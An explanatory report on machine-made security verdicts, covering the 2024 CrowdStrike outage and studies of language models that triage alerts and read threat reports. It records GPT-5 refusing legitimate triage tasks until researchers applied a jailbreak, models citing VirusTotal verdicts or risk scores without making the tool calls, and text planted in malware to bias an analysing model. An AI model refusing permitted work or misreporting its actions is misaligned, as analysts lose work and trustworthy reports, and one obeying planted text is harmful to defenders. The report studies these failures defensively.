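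Her check can be more or less independent, depending on how she does it. Ire's built-in validator is part of the system that makes the claims, so its approval counts for less than hers. But the mistaken claim about debugging came from the decompiler, and if she opens the file in the same one, she may well repeat the error. She would do better to use a different decompiler, or to run the program on an isolated machine and watch what it does. If several companies build such agents on the same language model, the agents' verdicts may share errors too.

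Attackers can also include text in malware to influence an AI system that analyzes it. The LOTUSLITE sample contains the plain text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda". Mustang Panda is a hacking group, and Acronis had attributed the malware to it with moderate confidence. Microsoft's researchers declined to treat the string as proof of authorship because it could be a leftover, a boast or a deliberate false clue, and they warned that such text can bias a language model's verdict. The sample also contains a function whose name suggests that it handles a network driver, but its code only makes the malware start when the user logs in. Ire noted the suspicious name and did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. A less careful agent might have relied on the name, and security teams that trusted its report would have written detection rules for something the malware doesn't do.

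## A detection update trusted on its record: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection rules to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company's engineers, not an AI model, wrote the rules. The case still matters for machine-made warnings because CrowdStrike relied largely on earlier successes when it released the file, much as a security team acts on an alert because the detector has usually been right.

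CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a sensor on each computer and updates it in two ways. The company releases new versions of the sensor software, which include its AI models. Between versions, it sends out small files of rules, called Rapid Response Content, that let the sensor look for new methods of attack without a change to its code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these rules as "behavioral heuristics", separate from the AI on the sensor.

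### A field that the sensor never filled

A rule of this kind works like a completed form. CrowdStrike's programmers build the blank form into the sensor, and an engineer enters a pattern in each field to detect a new attack. When something relevant happens on the computer, the sensor collects a value for each field, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares the values with the patterns.

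In February 2024 the company added a form for attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it failed:

1. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. Until July, every rule that used the form had a wildcard in the 21st field, a pattern that matches anything. The interpreter had no need to look at the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
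3. One of the two rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the interpreter looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address, which was invalid.
5. The sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake like this stops the whole computer.

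CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked every file for faulty rules before release. It compared the July rules with the form's definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed them. The tool that engineers used to write the rules relied on the same definition, so the validator's approval added little independent evidence that the rules were sound. Somebody had to run the new rules in the interpreter to find the mismatch, but CrowdStrike ran only a test rule there, when it introduced a form.

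The definition was correct that the sensor should supply 21 values, but nobody had checked that it did. The company later changed the sensor to supply all 21.

### From release to recovery

- **28 February 2024.** CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11, which contains the new form.
- **5 March.** The form passes a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads. CrowdStrike releases the first rule the same day.
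- **8 to 24 April.** Three more rules follow. All four work as expected.
- **19 July, 04:09 UTC.** CrowdStrike releases two more rules, and Windows computers start to crash.
- **19 July, 05:27 UTC.** The company withdraws the faulty file, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that connect after this time are safe.
- **24 July.** More than 97% of Windows sensors are back online compared with the week before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).
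- **29 July.** The figure reaches about 99%. It normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

Recovery took days because withdrawing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Schmidt (2025) recalls in *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* that some administrators had to go to thousands of computers in person.

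Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Bitkom and BSI's *CrowdStrike* (2024), a survey by Germany's digital industry association and its federal cybersecurity agency, found that almost half of the affected German companies had to halt operations for a time.

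### What the earlier successes had tested

CrowdStrike said it released the July rules because of the stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and earlier successful releases of rules that used the same form.

None of this evidence concerned the 21st field. The company's automated tests of the form used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field, and the four earlier rules also had a wildcard there. Microsoft's driver certification programme had also tested each version of the sensor, but only with the rule files that existed at the time.

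The earlier rules had presumably run on millions of computers, some of them for more than four months, but this large record included no test of whether the sensor could handle a specific pattern in the 21st field. Adding more computers would not have changed this, because each one was repeating the same test.

The form's record was four successful releases in a row, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 53% (the upper 95% limit). CrowdStrike also had a record with its other rules. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it had used its validation and testing processes for a decade without such an incident (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). He said the checks missed a mismatch that "had not occurred before".

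A decade without a crash is good evidence that an ordinary rule won't crash anything, but weaker evidence that no rule ever will. If CrowdStrike had released one file a day, then by the 3/n rule ten years without a crash would still be compatible with one crash about every three years. CrowdStrike could also have easily checked whether the July file was ordinary by comparing it with the four earlier rules. The comparison would have shown that it was the first to put anything but a wildcard in the 21st field, which alone was a reason to try it on a test machine.

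### Why millions of machines failed together

All the affected computers had the same flaw in their sensors and received the same file within 78 minutes. An average failure rate does not show this kind of risk. Suppose two security products each run on 8.5 million computers, and each has a 0.1% chance of crashing any given computer during an update. With one product, every update crashes a random 8,500 machines, and help desks deal with them. With the other, 999 updates work everywhere and the thousandth crashes all 8.5 million. A customer with a single computer could not tell from its crash history which product it was running. Copies of a program routinely make the same mistake within the same hour, which separate people seldom do.

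Schmidt, who heads the security desk at the German technology publisher Heise, blames the outage on poor quality assurance. He writes that CrowdStrike practically did not test the update and sent it to all systems at once. The first charge is a little harsh, since the validator did check the file, but the company's own list of remedies largely supports his criticism. Some commentators instead blamed a monoculture, in which too many organisations relied on one supplier. Schmidt disagrees, because CrowdStrike has several strong competitors, and he thinks the failure would still have caused billions in damage if Windows ran on 30% of systems rather than 70%.

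CrowdStrike already had a more careful procedure for releasing its sensor software. As The Stack pointed out, new sensor versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike applied none of these steps to the rule files, so a cautious customer who ran an older sensor still received the July file if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

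### The remedies and what each would have caught

Most of the dates below come from CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of 6 August 2024. The last column follows from how the crash happened.

| Remedy | Status | Likely effect on the July fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields in the form and in the code when building the sensor | In use from 27 July | Stops the mismatch before the February release |
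| Test each field with a specific pattern | Done for all existing forms by 6 August | Crashes a test machine during development |
| Make the validator reject patterns for fields the sensor doesn't fill | Due by 19 August | Blocks the July file |
| Test every new rule, not just the first for each form | Test procedures updated by 6 August | Crashes a test machine in July, if the test runs the rule in the interpreter |
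| Make the interpreter check the length of the list before reading from it | Added on 25 July, due on existing sensors by 9 August | Prevents the crash, though the faulty rule still goes out |
| Release rules in stages | In use by Meyers's testimony in September | Limits the crash to the first group of machines |
| Let customers decide when and where to install rules | Available by 6 August, with finer controls to follow | Spares customers who wait, provided others go first |

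Any one of the first four would have been enough, but only because each happens to address this type of fault. A check catches only the faults someone thought to test for, and nobody at CrowdStrike had thought to test for this one. Staged release can limit the damage even from a fault nobody foresaw. The company sends the rule to a small group of machines, called a ring, watches them, and then either sends it to a larger ring or withdraws it. If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had again taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

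The ring has to be large enough to include machines on which the fault appears. The July fault appeared on practically any Windows machine that received the file, so a handful would have been enough. If a fault affects one machine in a thousand, the ring needs about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of including at least one affected machine.

The machines that get an update first also have to resemble the rest of the network. CRN reports that David Weston, who is responsible for Microsoft's operating-system security, recommends rings to protect against "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. Microsoft suggests that customers put their less valuable machines in the early rings for updates to Defender, its security product. This limits the damage from a bad update, but an update that works on office laptops may still fail on the servers that handle a hospital's records.

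Staging would have made no difference in March and April, because the four earlier rules would have passed through every ring without a crash and the mismatch would have remained in the sensor.

Staged release can also reveal whether a rule raises too many false positives. CrowdStrike lists sudden increases in detections among the problems staged release should catch, and Microsoft monitors false positives in each ring before expanding the release. Missed attacks are much harder to notice, because a faulty rule that misses the attack it was written for causes no crash and raises no alert, so it is released to the next ring as if it worked.

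Staging an update takes time, and Schmidt notes that customers who delay updates will be late to recognise the newest attacks. In this case the delay would have done little harm, since the July rules were meant to gather data on possible new techniques. The choice is harder for a vendor when a rule targets an attack already spreading from company to company, so a fixed waiting period for every rule would probably be a mistake.

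Microsoft has extended the practice to other vendors. According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in Microsoft's partner programme now have to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft was also about to give some of them an early version of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. A fault like the one in July would then probably stop only the security product and leave the computer running, though without that protection.

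### Outside checks on the remedies

Most of the evidence that CrowdStrike carried out these remedies comes from the company itself. Its *One Year Later* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike now distributes rules in rings, that customers can hold their machines on a chosen version of the rules, and that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode.

The company also hired two outside firms to review its code. It did not name them, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. A year later CrowdStrike wrote that regular outside reviews were continuing and had helped it improve the product, but it gave none of their findings.

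The German government agency BSI planned to review CrowdStrike's old and new test plans and to test whether the staged release worked, both by 30 September 2024 (*After global IT outages*, 2024). These checks would have been much better evidence than a company statement, but the announcement only lists what the agency intended to do.

Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said in Microsoft's post on its new requirements that CrowdStrike had "successfully met all the new standards". Microsoft runs the programme and would have had reason to object if he were wrong, so its decision to publish him is some evidence that the statement is true. Schmidt also describes measures by CrowdStrike and Microsoft as already in place, but reports no test of them. The claim that CrowdStrike made the changes would get only a 2, "probably true", in the Admiralty code, because these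 accounts may all come from CrowdStrike originally.

Customers can confirm some of CrowdStrike's changes themselves. The product includes controls for delaying or holding back rules, and a dashboard shows when each machine last received an update. An administrator who assigns test machines to an early group can therefore see whether they get new rules before the servers do. Customers can't see the validator's new checks, and a year without another outage wouldn't show that those checks work, because the old ones went ten years without one.

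## Language models that decide which alerts to close

Most alerts are harmless, so triage usually ends with an analyst closing the alert. Some SOCs now let a language model make that decision. If the model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst wastes some time but discovers the error. If it closes an alert about a real attack, probably nobody will look at that alert again.

### How people triage alerts

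Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), who all work at CrowdStrike, estimate in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* that an analyst spends about an hour on each alert. The SOC that supplied their data handles nearly a million events a quarter, which at that pace would take about 1,900 full-time analysts.

Many harmless alerts come from rules that worked as intended, matching a suspicious pattern in activity that was legitimate on that network. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these alerts benign triggers. To close one safely, an analyst needs local knowledge, such as who owns an account or whether maintenance was scheduled that night. Yang and colleagues, who measured the network alerts of one SOC in 2024, distinguish benign triggers from both true attacks and attack attempts. Attempts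 are hard to label. If someone scans a server for a flaw it doesn't have, the alert is correct but there may be nothing to do, and two careful analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to close it.

The volume of alerts leads to alert fatigue, in which overloaded analysts give each alert less attention. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and links burnout in SOCs to workload, poor support from management and the number of false positives. It draws on *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi and colleagues, 2022), which covered 21 practitioners from several organisations. It also draws on a study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that practitioners did not see false positives as their main problem and complained more about managers who cared mostly about metrics.

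These studies are closer to SOC work than the research on power stations and steel mills that Axelsson had to rely on. But interviews can't measure how many real attacks tired analysts dismiss by mistake. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a model that misses 5% of attacks is worse than the analysts it would replace.

### Why accuracy is a misleading score

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from real attacks, and a tool correctly classifies 95% of the attack alerts and 95% of the harmless ones.

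| | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless alerts | 495 | 9,405 |

Analysts now have 590 alerts to investigate instead of 10,000. About 16% of those are real attacks, compared with 1% of the original queue. The tool has also closed five alerts that were real attacks.

A language model that triages alerts with 95% accuracy can be less accurate than a program that closes every alert without reading it. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, that program is right 9,900 times, for an accuracy of 99%, but misses every attack. Because of this base-rate problem, accuracy is nearly useless for comparing triage tools when attacks are rare.

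Two other figures describe the closures better. The tool closes 95% of harmless alerts, which shows how much work it saves. Its closing precision, the share of its closures that are correct, is 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. Closing precision also depends on the base rate. If half the alerts were attacks, the same tool would have a closing precision of only 95%.

### CrowdStrike's classifier

Khanna and colleagues published a classifier in July 2026 that reads an alert from a Windows computer and labels it malicious or benign. The alert is a record with many fields, including the commands that started the suspicious program and its parent programs, how common the program is, and sometimes analysts' notes on related alerts.

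Analysts at a large SOC had already labelled the alerts. The researchers used eight weeks of them for training (388,336 alerts), the next two weeks for validation, meaning the choice of settings (59,162), and one further week for the test (42,686). They started from Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a fairly small language model that Nvidia lets anyone download, and went through four stages:

1. They wrote a prompt by hand, which got 62.0% of the validation alerts right, and let a program search for a better one. The search found a prompt that scored 87.5%, but it consisted of rigid rules, such as closing any alert about a sufficiently common program. They rejected it for one that scored 72.0% and made the model weigh several fields.
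2. They had the model write out its reasoning on the training alerts and trained it on the reasoning that reached the analysts' verdict. When the model was wrong, they gave it the right verdict and asked it to explain. It often just replied that the answer had been provided, so they used another model to filter such replies out. Accuracy rose to 81.7%.
3. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A verdict that matched the analyst's label, in the right format, earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Validation accuracy reached 87.7%.
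4. They trained a second copy of Nemotron as a calibrator, which reads the alert, the reasoning and the verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right.

The calibrator is necessary because the usual measure of confidence, the probability a model assigns to a label such as "benign", becomes unreliable when the model reasons before answering. That probability carries some information if the model outputs only a label. But once the model has written in its reasoning that an alert is benign, it assigns near certainty to that label whether or not the verdict is right.

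Asking an untrained model to judge the verdict did not work. Its scores clustered so tightly that no threshold could separate the reliable verdicts from the rest. At the strict setting for automatic closing, the tool closed none of the harmless alerts. This failure was safe because a SOC would notice at once that the tool closed nothing.

The full system was right 82.6% of the time on the test week. The researchers compared it with a version of the same model trained to give a label without reasoning.

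| High-confidence verdicts, test week | Label only | Reasoning and calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless alerts closed | 21.8% | 64.8% |
| Closing precision | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Share of malicious alerts prioritised | 34.7% | 53.0% |
| Precision of prioritising | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The new system was clearly better at finding malicious alerts to prioritise. It found 18.3 percentage points more of them, with slightly better precision. The gain of 43.0 points in closing harmless alerts is harder to judge because the two versions made mistakes at different rates. Analysts had told the researchers they would be comfortable with automatic closing at a precision of 98%. The new system met that target in the validation weeks, but its precision fell to 90.8% the following week.

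The researchers' accuracy and recall figures for a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 61% were malicious. If the sample resembles the whole test week, the label-only version closed roughly 3,600 harmless alerts and 60 malicious ones, while the new system closed roughly 10,800 harmless alerts and 1,100 malicious ones. The new system therefore closed about seven more harmless alerts for each additional malicious alert it closed. If each investigation takes an hour, that is worthwhile only if missing a malicious alert does less harm to the SOC than losing a day's work.

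The high share of malicious alerts makes the system look worse than it might in another SOC. It closed about 4% of the malicious alerts and 65% of the harmless ones. If those rates carried over to a queue in which 1% of alerts were malicious, only about one closure in 1,500 would be wrong. They may not carry over, since precision fell noticeably from one week to the next in the same SOC. Part of that drop probably came from choosing the calibrator and the threshold by their results on the validation alerts, which inflates the precision measured on those alerts. Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the alerts and recommend regular recalibration.

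The labels may also be wrong. Spending an hour on each of the 490,000 alerts in 11 weeks would have taken more than a thousand analysts, so the SOC's analysts presumably dealt with many quickly or in groups. The test measures how well the system imitates those analysts, so if 5% of their labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 95%, and one that had learned their mistakes could score higher.

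That may also explain why much larger general-purpose models did badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 66.6% of the sample and labelled 53% of the malicious alerts benign. Labelling every alert malicious would have scored about 61%. Opus had not been trained on hundreds of thousands of decisions by the same analysts. Missing local knowledge can also cause false alarms. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule.

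CrowdStrike built the system, chose the comparison and ran the test on alerts that outsiders don't have. The paper reports the drop in precision, which a marketing document might have left out. Still, customers should treat the paper's figures as a reason to test the system on their own alerts.

### When the model receives the evidence

CrowdStrike's classifier classifies a fixed record and cannot look anything up. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues tested models that can use tools. Their benchmark, SIABench, contains 135 triage tasks. In each task, the model receives an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, examines the recording with standard tools and decides whether the alert is correct.

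The alerts came from two public collections of traffic, one with 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, and the other with 5 real attacks and 30 false alarms.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 alerts | Accuracy, 35 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 97.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 51.4% |

Closing every alert in the smaller collection would score 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-5's result is more impressive, since it recognised all 80 false alarms and caught 52 of the 55 attacks. But with only 80 false alarms tested, the true rate at which it wrongly escalates them could still be almost 4%. The models may also have seen descriptions of these public collections in training.

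The models did worse on longer investigations. Jajodia and colleagues set 25 of these, with 229 questions in total. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in only 8 investigations and GPT-5 in only 5, although both answered over 80% of the questions correctly on average. When GPT-5 failed, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than giving up or running out of turns. The main causes were faulty commands and questions that depended on earlier ones. For example, if a model failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic, it also got every later question about the PDF wrong. Models sometimes misread the evidence too. When asked who was scanning the network, weaker models picked the address with the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for an address that tried many ports.

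GPT-5 treated some tasks as violations of its usage policy, so the researchers also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A SOC that relies on a model for triage would want to know how often the model refuses a task.

### When the model has to find the evidence

In practice, analysts have to find the right recording themselves. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, gives the model a single alert and tools to search for everything else. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a system that collects and searches logs. They then took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

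They tested five common ways of organising a language model's work, all with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The last row of the table shows their own system, AIDA. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51%) |
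| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |
| AIDA | Has separate roles investigate, object and decide | 7 (3%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks of the five, and the one that used the most computation missed the most.

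Of the 602 misses by the five approaches, 211 came after investigations in which no search returned any records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search did. An empty result may mean only that the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Some attacks may also leave few records and be hard for anyone to recognise, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these errors.

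The five approaches closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 18.4% of those were attacks, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the benchmark. An alert closed after an empty search was therefore about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so the model's decision to close it was no evidence that it was harmless.

The other 391 misses came after searches that returned at least one result. In some, the model may have misread good evidence, and in others it may have found the wrong records. Misreading is clearer in the self-reviews, where the model rereads its own reasoning and so gives a SOC little independent confirmation. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, mostly without new evidence. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132.

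The five approaches didn't all miss the same attacks, even though they used the same model. At least one of them escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed only about 9.

In AIDA, a Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict, and an ordinary program runs the searches. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, then looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge decides or asks for another round. The instructions treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence. They require either positive evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently complete search before an alert can be closed.

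In one case the Strategist labeled seven logins to the same email account within three minutes an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary's rebuttal was that a mail program reconnecting would look the same and that there had been no failed logins. The Judge correctly closed the alert. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, correctly each time.

All 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist would have escalated, so the Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the complete system each caught 50. The extra roles reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. AIDA's low miss rate therefore seems to come mainly from how it searches and how it treats missing evidence.

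The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught those 220 with no false alarms by escalating every alert from the two rules and closing the rest. AIDA caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms. Its developers had adjusted its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, though the five approaches still did badly on the same easy alerts.

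A second scenario, with more varied attacks, is therefore better evidence. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts there and raised two false alarms. This is promising, but with so few attack alerts, its true miss rate could still be about a fifth. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist because they had the same incomplete evidence.

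### Whether the model called the tool it cites

A model can also report a result for a search it never ran. The security software company Elastic tests for this by recording every tool call a model makes, with its inputs and results. It gives more than two dozen models the same 21 requests about a staged intrusion, hides the models' names from the graders, and compares each answer with the recorded calls.

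One request requires the model to look up a suspicious file's fingerprint on VirusTotal. Elastic uses the fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus engines flag on purpose, so the right answer never changes. In one recorded run, the lookup returned 65 detections. EICAR is so well known that a model might give the right verdict from memory, so a grader has to check the record of the run to see whether the model did the lookup.

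Elastic reports that some models stated a verdict without making the tool call it depended on, and that others invented a risk score for a user or a machine instead of looking it up. An answer without the calls it needed can score at most 6 points out of 10. That seems generous for a SOC, where an analyst who reads that VirusTotal has cleared a file will count it as corroboration, even if the model never queried VirusTotal and was only guessing.

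A recorded tool call is necessary evidence for closing an alert, but it isn't sufficient. Checking for recorded calls would miss most of the models' mistakes on ALERT-BENCH, because the models had made real searches. Elastic's requests also all concern one genuine intrusion, so its test would barely penalize a model that called everything malicious. Still, a SOC can easily copy the method by having an ordinary program reject any closure that cites a tool missing from the record.

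### What a mistake costs, and where to set the threshold

Whether to close an alert depends on the probability p that it is an attack, the cost C of investigating it, and the cost M of missing an attack. Closing the alert costs p × M on average and investigating it costs C, so closing is cheaper when p is below C/M.

Suppose an investigation costs $100 and a missed attack costs $1 million. The SOC should then close an alert only if its chance of being an attack is below 1 in 10,000. In the example with 10,000 alerts, about 1 in 1,900 closed alerts was an attack, which is above that limit. The five misses would cost $5 million, while investigating all 9,410 closed alerts would cost $941,000. If a missed attack cost $100,000, the misses would cost $500,000, and closing the alerts would be cheaper. The two options cost the same when a missed attack costs about $188,000.

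The threshold should vary within a single network, since an attack on a server that controls everyone's passwords does far more damage than one on a spare laptop. Applying the threshold also requires a calibrated probability for each alert, which CrowdStrike's calibrator attempts to provide.

By this reckoning, the analysts who accepted a closing precision of 98% were fairly lenient. At that precision, one closure in 50 is wrong, so automatic closing is worthwhile on average only if the harm from one miss is less than the benefit of avoiding 50 investigations. The analysts may have assumed that the same intrusion would set off other alerts. That is often true, and a single directory search produced 126 of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH. But the other alerts help little if the same model closes all of them for the same reason.

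The formula doesn't account for analysts missing attacks too, which means an investigation doesn't save the whole of M. It also assumes that a SOC can investigate every alert above the threshold, and many can't. A SOC with time for 600 investigations should choose the 600 alerts most likely to be attacks, weighted by what is at stake. The model then has to rank alerts correctly, and the accuracy of its stated probabilities matters less.

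### Limiting what the model may close

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a blunter safeguard in a simulated company network based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. When a language model triaged alerts on its own, it removed 90% of the false positives it saw. It also kept all alerts about 31% to 44% of the attacks from reaching an analyst.

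Canale then added a fixed policy. Any alert that other software had given a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst. The model decided the rest, and could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident. In the first three simulations, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide. In three new simulations, it missed four attacks.

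The complete system still found only 61% of attacks in the first simulations and 57% in the new ones, because the earlier detectors missed many. It found 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. These are one author's results on invented events, and Canale describes the setting as favourable to the design. Even so, the main lesson is probably sound: a SOC does not need to know a model's error rate to decide which alerts the model must never close.

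The same study is a reason to be careful with CrowdStrike's training method. Canale also used reinforcement learning on a small triage model. The model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training, and between 43% and 86% after it across the six runs. CrowdStrike tested its classifier on the week immediately after the validation data, when most attacks were probably of familiar types.

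Attackers can also plant text in the data a model reads, in the hope of persuading it that an attack is harmless.

### Rechecking closed alerts

A SOC learns about false alarms because an analyst investigates each one. To learn about missed attacks, it has to investigate some of the closed alerts as if the model had never seen them. Otherwise, a model that gets worse at recognising attacks will appear to improve because the queue gets shorter.

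Closed alerts may also become training data. If a SOC treats a wrongly closed alert as confirmed harmless, the next version of the model learns to repeat the mistake.

Random rechecks find very little. In the example above, an analyst who rechecked 300 of the 9,410 closed alerts would have an 85% chance of finding none of the five attacks. Even if all 300 were harmless, the 3/n rule means that up to 1% of the closed alerts, or about 94, could still be attacks. The tool escalated 95 attacks, so after 300 hours of rechecking the SOC could not rule out that the tool was missing about half of all attacks.

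The SOC can do better by rechecking more of the closures that are likely to be wrong, such as those with low confidence, on important machines or for which the model found no records. It should still include some random closures, because the model may make high-confidence errors that nobody has anticipated. When the SOC estimates the overall error rate, it has to correct for having checked some groups more often than others.

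Measuring the miss rate takes less work with staged attacks than with random rechecks. If the SOC's testers set off 60 alerts and the model escalates all of them, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 5%. The rechecks are then needed mainly for attacks the testers would not think to stage.

Whoever rechecks an alert should run their own searches without seeing the model's verdict or reasoning. Interviews by Thurner and colleagues suggest why. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they spoke to 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, and the rest were managers or specialists who test defences by attacking them. Almost all rated over-reliance on a model's output as the greatest of the five risks they were asked about. A few admitted that they didn't always check that output. One manager expected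 people to skip a review because the tool had worked so far, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making the decisions without anyone having chosen that.

Most interviewees wanted models to assist analysts rather than replace them, and a majority thought a model should err towards false alarms. As one head of security put it, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." His company, with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. An analyst elsewhere argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

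The sample is small, mostly Western European and limited to people who had already used language models, so it can't show how common these views are. The interviewees' beliefs about the models may also be outdated or mistaken. Thurner and colleagues cite one study of actual behaviour, in which Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in a single SOC asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding what they were looking at and seldom left important decisions to the model.

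Some of the practitioners thought the rechecks would be difficult to staff because only experienced analysts could reliably spot a model's errors. Others thought the models were most useful to junior staff. Junior analysts traditionally learn the job by triaging routine alerts. If a model closes those alerts, a SOC will need another way to train the people who check its work, and doing the rechecks might be a good way to start their training.

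## Threat reports read and written by language models

Unlike an alert, which concerns one event on one machine, a threat report may run to dozens of pages. It usually describes an attack on somebody else and mixes first-hand observations with background on other attackers. Security teams want language models to read these reports and extract what the teams can act on, such as a flaw to patch or a domain to block. Agencies and companies also use the models to edit or write reports. Errors in either task can be hard to spot because they appear as a single name or number in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

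### Extracting facts from 350 real reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 reports about hacking groups. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. Earlier researchers had mostly given models single sentences or short paragraphs, and reported precision between 83% and 89%. The 2025 paper's reports covered campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020, so the models had probably seen many of the facts in training.

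Other researchers had already recorded the facts of each campaign in a hand-checked dataset, which served as ground truth. Each model had to extract four things from a report:

- the group responsible
- the campaign, meaning the group's name together with the date the attacks began
- the flaws the group exploited, each identified by its CVE number in the public catalogue of known flaws
- the attack vector, or way in, chosen from a fixed list that included email attachments and compromised suppliers

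The table gives precision and recall for each item, for models that received instructions but no worked examples.

| Item (precision / recall) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 87% / 87% | 89% / 89% | 89% / 89% |
| Campaign | 72% / 72% | 77% / 77% | 74% / 74% |
| Exploited flaws | 67% / 87% | 69% / 90% | 72% / 90% |
| Attack vector | 53% / 75% | 68% / 74% | 67% / 83% |

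If the attackers in a set of reports had exploited 100 flaws, GPT-4o would list 87 of them and about 43 wrong ones. A team that patched all 130 would waste some effort on the 43, but it would worry more about the 13 that GPT-4o missed. The wrong answers come largely from background material. A report on one group often mentions other groups that used the same trick, or flaws that the group exploited years earlier, and the models mistook these for details of the attack in question. In one demonstration, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph but added wrong answers when given the whole report.

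The comparison with earlier studies doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since those studies also used different texts and asked for different facts.

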